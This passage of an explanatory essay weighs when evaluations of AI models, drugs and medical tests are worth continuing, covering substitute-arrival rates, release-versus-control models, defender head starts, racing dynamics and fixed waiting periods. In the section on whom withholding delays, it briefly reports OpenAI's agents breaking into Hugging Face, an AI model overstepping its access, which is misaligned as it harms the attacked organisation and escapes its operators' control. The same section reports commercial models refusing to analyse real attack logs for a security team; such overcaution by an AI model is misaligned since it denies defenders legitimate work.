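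Interviewing is free and the company gains nothing by rejecting an applicant early, so it has no reason to reject anyone before it has to, and rejecting is then no different from deferring.

Users can't access a model whether its developer has cancelled it or is still evaluating it, so news reports could disagree over whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or scrapped it. Deferring a release can also be easier than refusing it, because the developer doesn't have to defend a final judgement.

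Deferring a decision has the same effect as refusing only if the product stays off the market in the meantime. When a regulator is considering a recall, the product stays on sale while it deliberates, so deferring has the same effect as approving. The equivalence also depends on waiting having no drawbacks. A developer that keeps evaluating a model pays for staff and computing, and someone may steal the model before the evaluation ends. Once a good result has become unlikely enough, a developer facing these drawbacks should openly refuse to release the model and stop testing.

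### The evaluation against the substitute

A simple calculation shows how often an evaluation will finish in time. Suppose evaluations finish at rate μ and substitutes arrive at rate λ, both constant, so that the average times are 1/μ and 1/λ. In any short interval, the chances of the two events are in the ratio μ to λ. The evaluation therefore finishes first with probability

μ / (μ + λ).

If a substitute takes four months on average and an evaluation takes one, the rates are 1/4 and 1 a month, and the evaluation finishes first 80% of the time. In the second column of the table, as in the formula, evaluations vary in length. In the third, the evaluation takes exactly the time planned, so the probability that it finishes first is e^(−λt) for an evaluation of length t.

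| Length of evaluation | Finishes first, substitute in 4 months on average | Same, with a fixed-length evaluation | Finishes first, substitute in 8 months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| 3 months | 57% | 47% | 73% |
| 12 months | 25% | 5% | 40% |

The long evaluation looks much worse in the third column because it can't finish early by luck.

These probabilities reduce the value of an evaluation. In the earlier example of a model with a 10% chance of a dangerous capability, a perfect test was worth 9 units if the only alternatives were releasing the model freely and withholding it. If the arrival of a substitute would make the result worthless, a three-month test is worth 0.57 × 9, or about 5 units, and a twelve-month test is worth about 2. Neither figure includes what users lose while they wait.

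Assuming that substitutes appear at a constant rate exaggerates the danger of a short delay. Rivals need time to train a model, so a substitute is probably less likely to appear in the first week than in the sixteenth week. If the risk rises over time, Frazier and Yu's result applies, and the developer should accept weaker evidence in the fourth month than in the first.

### How long substitutes take to arrive

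The best measurements are for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Its *Open-weight models* reports a May 2026 finding that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

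The lag is longer on some specific abilities. On Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI warned that the narrower gap gives cyber defenders less time to prepare.

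Open models may be further behind than these numbers suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months than four, as in the last column of the table.

The average lag between models is also only a rough guide to how long a withheld model would go unmatched. Rivals can learn from a model once it is on sale, for example by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Keeping a model private prevents this, so a withheld model would probably go unmatched for longer than the average lag. But the figures count only open-weight models, and a closed rival may come sooner. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*,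 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already done well in AISI's tests when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish.

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for 264 days after announcing it, until November 2019. In August, a little over six months after the announcement, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They reported similar performance. For about the last ten weeks that OpenAI withheld its model, anyone could download a copy of the same size.

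*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares GPT-2 with four later releases. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced the models. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. But Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. Few hospitals or small criminal groups have that many, so they may be able to download a model long before they can run it.

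### What a substitute does to the threshold

A substitute for a withheld model reduces both the harm that withholding prevents and the benefit that users lose. The existence of a substitute is therefore not enough reason on its own for the developer to release its model, although many assume it is.

In the earlier example, withholding prevents 100 units of harm or loses 10 units of benefit, which gives a threshold of 9%. Suppose a rival's model would cause 90% of the harm anyway and give users 90% of the benefit. Withholding would then prevent only 10 units of harm or lose 1 unit of benefit, so the threshold is still 1/11, or 9%. The stakes are a tenth as large, but the better choice at any given probability is the same.

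The arrival of a substitute weakens the case for further testing, however, because the test does as much harm as before. With an evaluation that is right nine times in ten and does 0.2 units of harm, the middle zone, where further testing is worthwhile, shrinks from 1.3–46% to 3.3–37%. The developer therefore has a reason to stop evaluating sooner, whichever way it then decides.

The threshold moves only if the substitute serves attackers and ordinary users unequally. If it replaces 80% of the harm but only half of the benefit, withholding prevents 20 units of harm and loses 5 units of benefit, and the threshold rises to 20%. If it replaces half of the harm and 90% of the benefit, withholding prevents 50 units of harm and loses 1 unit of benefit, and the threshold falls to 2%. So the developer needs to know how easily each group can switch to the substitute.

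### Whom withholding delays

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its security team used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Commey recounts that the team first tried leading models through commercial services, which refused to process real attack commands because their safeguards treated the material as dangerous. The restrictions slowed the team down, and it finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers.

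Commey models this problem with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal a model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, have fewer ways to get access. Opportunistic attackers will use a dangerous model if it is easy to get but won't look for a substitute. Here, "restriction" means the developer runs the model on its own servers and controls who may use it, and "release" means publishing the weights.

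Let λ be the yearly rate at which a group finds an adequate substitute while access is restricted. The chance that the group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), which is also how much release adds to the group's chance of having the capability at that date. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so these attackers take just over a year on average and defenders about 17 months.

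After one year, release has added 39 percentage points to sophisticated attackers' chance of access and 50 to defenders'. It has added almost 100 points for opportunistic attackers, who would almost never have found a substitute. The argument that "attackers will get it anyway" therefore applies to sophisticated attackers but not to opportunistic ones. It can fail even for sophisticated attackers if they find substitutes slowly (λ = 0.2) and defenders find them quickly (λ = 1.5), because release then adds 3.7 times as much to these attackers' chance of access as to defenders'.

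### When release beats control

Commey derives a threshold speed of substitution, above which releasing the weights is better than controlling access. Let G be the total harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the capability from the first day, with later harm counting for less at a discount rate ρ. If they find a substitute at rate λ, control prevents only the share ρ/(λ + ρ) of that harm. Let L be the amount by which release would be worse than control if those attackers could never find a substitute. L includes misuse by opportunists and the fact that nobody can recall published weights, minus the benefits to defenders and other users. Release is better when the attackers would do enough of the harm anyway, that is, when λ/(λ + ρ) is greater than L/G. Writing θ for L/G, the threshold is

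λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35 a year. If θ is 0.75, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so release is better if sophisticated attackers would find a substitute within about eleven months on average. If θ is 0.9, they would have to find one within about four months on average. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunistic misuse is severe, control is better however fast substitutes arrive. If θ is zero or less, release is better from the start.

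If a substitute takes four months to appear on average, λ is 3 a year, and control prevents 0.35/3.35, or about 10%, of the harm from sophisticated attackers. This share is low partly because the model assumes that a capability stays equally harmful for ever, apart from discounting. Suppose instead that defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits, so that the danger fades at a rate of 2 a year and lasts six months on average. Leaving the discount rate aside, the same average delay then prevents 2/(3 + 2), or 40%, of the harm. Whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on what defenders do during it.

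Commey also compares four policies numerically, in a version of the model where large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate damage. With the illustrative numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model 1.72 years early and then publish its weights with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, followed by controlled access and then publication with few restrictions. The exact length of the head start means little, since it is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed.

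The ranking changes easily with the inputs. Commey varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with few restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the input ranges, and in 32.3% when Commey widened them. These are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities, so a reader can't conclude that controlled access is usually wrong.

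The table shows the share of combinations in which controlled access was best when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk of a large loss at the controlling company | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |

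The speed of substitution matters less here than the amount of casual misuse or the benefits of access, though it dominates public argument about rival releases. Commey warns that nobody has measured the inputs, and that the lag between release dates doesn't measure how long a particular group of attackers needs to find a substitute.

### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give defenders access before everyone else. The head start works only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, Commey shows that the chance of success is

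μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the race formula with deployment in place of evaluation. The second accounts for the release date. In one of Commey's boundary cases, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the head start lasts a year. The chance of success is about 0.11, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise it, to 1/9. A long exclusive period can thus be nearly useless if defenders are slow.

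Under Commey's illustrative rates, defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, which gives a limit of 72%. If attackers needed only four months, the limit would be 45%. A developer that wants to improve these odds may do better by helping defenders install their fixes than by extending the head start.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the same policy as a game. An AI developer first chooses when to release a model. A defender and an attacker then race over newly discovered software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Each side takes one action a week, and its chance of success depends on the model it can use.

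Each side's expected time is the sum of 1 divided by each of its success rates. The table uses Landolt and colleagues' estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview, and assumes a single flaw and no copying of the defender's patch.

| Who has the newer model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
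| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

When both sides have the same model, the attacker is ahead because the defender has more steps to complete. Giving Mythos Preview to both sides makes each faster but doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. This is because the newer model improves the attacker's success rates more than the defender's, above all in writing exploits. Giving it to the defender alone puts the defender ahead. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the capability gap between the two sides, not the overall level of capability. That gap stays at zero whether a developer withholds the model from everyone or releases it to everyone.

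Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues report that it gave selected partners early access, and that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public could use the model. They calculate that the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks when two flaws are at stake, which lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 with immediate public release. When they varied the success rates within their uncertainty, some head start was better than none in 80% to 95% of cases for each of four successive model releases.

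That is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weak evidence for the 24-week figure. Five simulated experts, all versions of GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. The cost of delay is an assumption. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks.

The calculation also omits rival developers, which Landolt and colleagues leave to future work. They assume the attacker stays a full generation behind until the head start ends. If substitutes arrive after four months on average, there is only about a 25% chance that none appears within the 24-week head start, and the defender's exclusive access lasts about 13 weeks on average. Fixes that defenders ship in those weeks still help, so rivals shorten the best head start without making it pointless.

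### Whether a rival's release makes caution pointless

Developers now take rivals into account in their own safety policies. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic went further in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. It dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

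Supporters of such provisions argue that withholding a model protects nobody from attackers who already have an equivalent one. They add that a careful developer that holds back loses customers and money, and so loses influence over how the industry and governments handle AI.

Commey tests the first claim on a state that already holds an adequate substitute. Restricting the model can't take that capability away, so the decision depends on other effects. Publishing the weights is better if the yearly gains to defenders and other users exceed the yearly increase in opportunistic misuse plus ρ times the one-off loss from no longer being able to recall the model. In Commey's illustrative numbers, the gains to other users are 0.26 a year, the extra misuse is 0.21 and the recall term is 0.13, so defenders would have to gain more than 0.08 a year for publishing to be better. The numbers are invented,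 but the example shows that a rival's release doesn't settle the question even when the most dangerous attackers have nothing more to gain.

The claim is weaker still when the substitute isn't equivalent. The best open models are 8 points behind the best closed ones in Epoch's figures, and with a four-month lag they match an earlier closed model, not the one under evaluation. A rival's closed model with strong safeguards doesn't give an attacker an adequate substitute either. OpenAI's provision accounts for this by applying only when the rival lacks comparable safeguards. Anthropic's condition is easier to meet, because a company with several close competitors may rarely have a significant lead.

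The claim about influence is harder to test. Being first brings real gains, but the developer that receives them also judges whether the rival's release justifies lower safeguards. Commey points out that a company can gain from releasing a model while the harms of misuse fall on other people, and can equally gain from keeping it restricted, because customers then depend on the company. A company's own interest is therefore a poor guide to whether it should release or restrict a model.

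### Weeks against months

Critics reply that most delays are short compared with the time substitutes take to arrive. GPT-6 Astra appeared 27 days after OpenAI announced its doubts. If substitutes arrive at a constant rate, after four months on average, the chance that one appears within 27 days is about 20%. For the 50 days between the news about GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of its successor, it is 34%. Both figures are probably too high, since a substitute is less likely to arrive early in the period. For a delay as long as GPT-2's 264 days, the chance is 89%, and a copy of GPT-2 did appear.

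So the critics are right about evaluations that last a few weeks, and the supporters have a better case against those that last most of a year. Short delays also don't add up unless a company needs the income or experience from one release to build the next. Otherwise, a company that spends four weeks evaluating each model makes every release four weeks later than it would have been, but the delay doesn't grow.

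Critics also argue that a second release can do harm that the first did not. Commey's model supports them where the second release is easier to obtain or use. An attacker without 64 specialised processors gains little from Kimi K3's weights but could gain a great deal from a smaller model of equal ability. A much cheaper second release could also bring in attackers who could not afford the first. Commey reports AISI's estimate that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though these figures cover only the use of the model.

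The argument about recall is strongest for open weights, which a developer can publish later but can't take back. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 when the American government restricted it. Someone who steals or distils the model in the meantime may keep the capability, but the company can still cut off everyone else. A long evaluation is therefore easier to justify before publishing weights than before opening an online service, even though a rival's release puts the same pressure on the developer in both cases.

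### The race that the argument feeds

If every developer lowers its precautions because its rivals might, they all help to bring about the situation they feared. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI system first, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's system is safe with probability s, the level of precaution the winner chose, from 0 to 1. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

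Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leading team is ahead by Δ, measured as the amount of precaution the other team would have to give up to draw level. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and the other's at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If the leader chooses precaution s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower then wins with a safe system with probability of about s − Δ, whereas staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. It overtakes if the first is larger, which happens when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford precautions only up to

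s = Δ/e,

and if Δ is greater than e, it can be completely safe.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, with a lead of 0.2 and complete hostility (e = 1), the winner's system is safe only 20% of the time. Halving the hostility doubles the figure to 40%, while halving the lead instead cuts it to 10%. They also found that the race can become more dangerous when more teams compete or when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are may keep precautions it would drop if it knew they were level.

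This supports the concern about competitor provisions, because the precautions depend on the lead and not on how dangerous the system is. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which any loss of speed can mean losing the race. AI developers release new models several times a year, and a company in second place can take the lead within months. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra although it had close rivals, whereas a developer in the model with a small lead could not wait without risking the whole race.

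The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than its rival's makes a race to the bottom less likely but doesn't rule one out. If several developers adopted the same rule, they could all lower their safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful company. OpenAI also requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but this would prevent such a race only if the company considered how its own adjustment would affect what its rivals do next.

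## Ways to bring testing to an end

Competition pushes a developer to finish its evaluations but puts little pressure on a regulator or a doctor. Both can still stop testing in good time if they settle some questions before the results come in.

### Writing down the action first

Before ordering a test, a doctor can write down what to do after each possible result. If the plan is the same for every result, the doctor doesn't order the test. The man with typical angina would not need his exercise test, because most doctors would write "treat" after either result. The doctor needs only an honest guess about what they would do, not exact probabilities.

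Deciding in advance how to act on each possible result guards against the mistake made by the loan officers in Bastardi and Shafir's study, who judged a $5,000 debt more leniently after waiting to learn its size. Someone who has already decided to turn the applicant down whether the debt is $5,000 or $25,000 has no reason to wait.

Kullgren and colleagues (2018) tried a looser kind of commitment in six American clinics. They invited clinicians to promise to avoid several low-value services, and reminded them when a patient came in with a relevant complaint. Orders for back pain scans fell by about one percentage point, while orders for headache scans did not clearly change. A general promise is weaker than a plan for a particular patient, so the result doesn't settle how effective written plans would be.

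Decision rules give emergency doctors something closer to a written plan by identifying patients who need no test. One rule for blood clots in the lung has eight questions. If the doctor already thinks a clot is unlikely and all eight answers are reassuring, the doctor stops testing. Freund and colleagues (2018) tested the rule in 14 French emergency departments with 1,916 patients. Each department used the rule for one period and its usual practice for another, in random order. Doctors ordered a CT scan for 13% of patients under the rule and 23% under usual practice.

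One patient in the rule group had a missed clot during the next three months, compared with none in the other group. One case among 962 patients means the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which is still below the 1% to 2% risk that American emergency physicians accept when they send patients with chest pain home. Doctors also found fewer clots at the first visit under the rule (14 against 26). Chance may explain part of that gap, but since only one of the missing clots appeared later, some of the others were probably too small to matter.

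A good rule doesn't guarantee fewer tests. In a trial reported in 2009, Stiell and colleagues introduced a rule for neck injuries in Canadian emergency departments. Imaging fell from 62% to 53% of patients in the hospitals with the rule and rose from 53% to 59% in the comparison hospitals, and they found no missed fractures. In their similar trial of a rule for head injuries, reported in 2010, CT scans rose from 63% to 76% of patients in the hospitals with the rule and from 68% to 74% in the others.

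Other researchers have tried to change how often doctors order tests without telling them which patients to leave out. Eccles and colleagues (2001) attached short reminders to X-ray reports sent to British general practices, and requests for X-rays of the knee and lower back fell by about 20%. Telling practices how many they ordered reduced requests by only about 1%. Feedback had a larger effect in Australia, where O'Connor and colleagues (2022) wrote to general practitioners who ordered many scans of bones and joints. Over the next year these doctors requested 27.7 scans per 1,000 consultations, compared with 30.4 among similar doctors who got no letter. When Feldman and colleagues (2013) displayed the fees for some laboratory tests at Johns Hopkins Hospital, orders for those tests fell by 8.6%, while orders for tests without a displayed fee rose by 5.6%. Sedrak and colleagues (2017) also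 displayed fees, in three Philadelphia hospitals, and found no overall change in orders.

These trials mostly measured the number of tests ordered, so they are weaker evidence than the French trial. That number can fall because doctors drop useful tests along with useless ones, and the studies of underuse suggest that many useful tests could be lost this way.

Written plans most often fail when a result comes up that they don't cover. The Denver man's doctors expected his chest X-ray to be normal and had no plan for a shadow on the lung. In AI evaluation plans, the missing case is usually a test that gives no usable result. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were too far apart to use, and a plan that covered only "capable" and "not capable" would not have helped. Precautionary classification covers this case. Plans also fail when the people who wrote them don't keep to them, as when Anthropic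 abandoned its pledge to pause development.

### Deadlines, and who gains from the default

A deadline ends a series of tests only if people know what will happen if it passes without a decision. That default outcome also determines who gains by stalling.

American chemicals law has tried both defaults with the same 90-day deadline. Under the 1976 law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. Companies had little reason to pay for tests that might raise doubts when the agency's silence was enough to let them proceed, and the EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. In 2016, Congress changed the default so that the company must wait until the EPA has reached a conclusion about the risk. The agency then had less reason to finish on time, because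 missing the deadline no longer let the company go ahead. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the EPA typically completed fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days.

Suppose a company gains G if its product goes ahead, and a full review would approve the product with probability q. If an unfinished review ends in approval by default, the company is certain to gain G by stalling, but its expected gain from cooperating is only q × G. If the default is refusal, it gains nothing by stalling. The default should therefore go against whoever holds the missing information. In an AI evaluation this is usually the developer, which controls access to the model and its records. But a default of refusal gives the evaluators no reason to hurry, so they need another reason to finish.

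Even a deadline that everyone respects may not bring an early decision. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) study tests that let an investigator check the evidence after every observation. The evidence total starts at 1, and the investigator rejects the starting hypothesis when it reaches a fixed threshold, which is 20 for a 5% chance of a false alarm. Clerico and colleagues prove that, for measurements that follow a bell curve, the best test never rejects before the deadline if only a rejection by the deadline counts and an early one is worth no more than a late one.

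For example, an investigator plans to take 100 measurements of a model's behaviour and call the model dangerous if they total more than 16.4. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and averages zero if the model is harmless. After 50 measurements, the total is already 30, which would happen with a harmless model only about once in 90,000 times. Yet the evidence stands at 19.4, just short of the 20 needed for an alarm, because the other 50 measurements could still bring the total back below 16.4. An early alarm would use up some of the permitted false alarms and gain nothing, so the test allows an alarm only after the last measurement.

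Observations carry no penalty in this model. Frazier and Yu's model penalizes each one slightly, so its stopping lines move closer together before the deadline. An office whose staff lose nothing by waiting is closer to the model of Clerico and colleagues, although their proof concerns statistical tests and officials have other motives. There is some evidence of the same pattern in drug regulation. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that after Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing drugs, approvals were concentrated in the last two months before each deadline. They also found that drugs approved in those months later had more safety problems, but the FDA disputed the data.

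Clerico and colleagues get earlier decisions by letting the value of an answer decline steadily, but if it declines too fast, many dangerous models go undetected. In one version, the value falls by about 63% over every T observations. The investigator then weighs the evidence more aggressively. Suppose a dangerous model would shift the average measurement by 0.25. With T at 32, the best constant strategy is to bet as if the shift were 0.5, and the test will still catch a dangerous model eventually. With T at 16, the investigator bets as if the shift were 0.75, and the chance of ever catching the model is at most 37%.

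### Acting now and confirming later

Sometimes a decision-maker can't wait for good evidence, so they act provisionally and promise to check later. Through its accelerated approval programme, begun in 1992, the FDA approves some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, that are reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

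Most of these provisional decisions do end. Liu, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, 10 had been removed from the label, and 7 were still open after a median of more than six years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer or better lives for patients in only 20 of the 46 uses, so at least 9 of the conversions rested on weaker evidence.

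The delays can be long because a company already selling its drug has little to gain from a trial that might end those sales. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 drug applications had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial was past its original completion date, in one case by nearly twelve years.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, is the best-known failure. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial of 463 women in which 36% of those given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The confirmatory trial, which had 1,708 participants and took about nine years, found almost no difference, with 11.0% giving birth before 35 weeks on the drug and 11.5% on placebo.

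Approving the drug had made the trial harder to run. An American woman who could get Makena from her doctor had little reason to join a trial that might give her a placebo, and most participants came from Russia and Ukraine. The manufacturer then argued that the results might not apply to American women, who were at higher risk. The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019. A year later the agency proposed withdrawal, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. Makena stayed on sale until the FDA withdrew it in April 2023, four years after the company announced that the trial had failed.

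In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval, which helps with recruitment as well as delay. Companies must now report progress every six months, and the FDA can penalise those that don't pursue the trial diligently and withdraw approval through a faster procedure. A company's promise to check its drug now comes with a date and a consequence, but the law is too recent for a fair count of late trials before and after.

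Developers act provisionally when they give a new AI model to selected users first. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Limited release has an advantage over accelerated approval because few people have the product while its safety is in doubt and the company can end their access in a day.

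Limited release studies the wrong users, much as Makena's confirmatory trial studied the wrong women. Developers give early access to people they trust, whose use shows how helpful the model is and what accidents it causes but reveals little about what attackers would do with it. Developers also have no equivalent of the confirmatory trial. To borrow from the 2022 law, a developer would have to name the evaluation that will determine wider release, give its date, and state what happens to existing access if that date is missed.

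### Fixed waiting periods

A waiting period keeps something out of use for a set number of days, whatever the tests find. Amodei proposed one for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers must slow down. He outlined legislation with five elements, including a speed limit on AI models that help to build their successors, and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken.

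The steps end in different ways. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the delay applies to the start of pretraining, the first stage of training.

| What is on hold | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress |
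| General release of some new models | No date | Better classifiers, the software that detects misuse |
| Full internal use of one model | No date | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days | The calendar |
| The same use, under the proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | The calendar, unless an agency lengthens the wait |

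Only the 14-day wait is certain to end on its own. The release hold depends on a standard that Amodei did not quantify, and the training delay has an earliest end date but no deadline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted that delay, so there is no specific fault to fix that would end it. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The release hold does not cover every release, since Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

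A wait with a fixed end date may end before anyone has learned anything. In the earlier example, a model had a 20% chance of having a hidden dangerous capability, and evaluators would find it at a rate of 0.5 a month. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 17% after 14 days, compared with 8.5% after 60 days and 5.4% after 90 days.

Its main purpose is to slow things down, and the arithmetic for that is more favorable. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If all of the speed-up comes from better models, researchers who must use models 14 days old work 2.6% more slowly than they otherwise would. The table compares this with a future in which research speed doubles every three months.

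| Waiting period | Slowdown if research speed doubles every year | Slowdown if it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.6% | 10% |
| 60 days | 11% | 37% |
| 90 days | 16% | 50% |

A fixed wait therefore slows research most when models are improving fastest, without anyone having to decide that the danger has grown. This effect is a better argument for a fixed wait than its length in days.

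A more detailed model gives delays of a similar size. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. He calls the assumption that the rule covers every improvement generous. The proposal applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make many small upgrades without triggering it.

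By the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. The two assessments differ because a later start to pretraining can set a company back several weeks in the market but hardly delays progress towards automated research, since smaller experiments continue in the meantime, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports.

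The other objection is that outsiders can't check any of this. Tech Trenches, a newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The company also decides which research counts as capabilities work, which must wait 14 days, and which counts as safety work, which need not. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because its share prospectus had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and false statements there carry legal risk. METR and other outside evaluators now work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. They could confirm the dates and check the exemption for safety research if their agreement allows them to publish what they find. Anthropic could also drop these steps, since Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar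 la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents them as experiments and not permanent commitments.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a rule under which testing would end on the basis of evidence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Amodei also favours blocking models that cross a threshold without matching improvements in safety, but he would leave an agency to set the thresholds and doesn't suggest where they should be.

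Unlike a fixed wait, such a rule can't end testing before the evidence is good enough, but it may never end testing if the evidence stays mixed or nobody has defined "adequate". A developer could combine the two by setting a minimum wait, a written standard for going ahead, and a date on which it must either go ahead or publish what is still missing. Anthropic's January date comes close to this, but the company has not published the standard.

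### Naming what would reopen the question

People keep testing partly because a closed decision feels final. A decision is less final if the decision-maker states in advance which new facts would reopen it. Doctors do this when they send patients home and tell them to come back if a fever lasts more than three days or a pain moves.

This can raise both thresholds substantially. In the worked example, a sick patient gains 9 units from treatment. Suppose that 80% of sick patients who go home develop a clear warning sign and return, and that late treatment keeps 90% of its benefit. Ignoring false alarms, a sick patient who goes home now loses on average only 28% of the 9 units, or about 2.5. The testing threshold rises from 1.5% to 5.1%, and the treatment threshold from 10% to 28%. A patient with a 3% chance of being sick, who would otherwise need a test, can go home without one.

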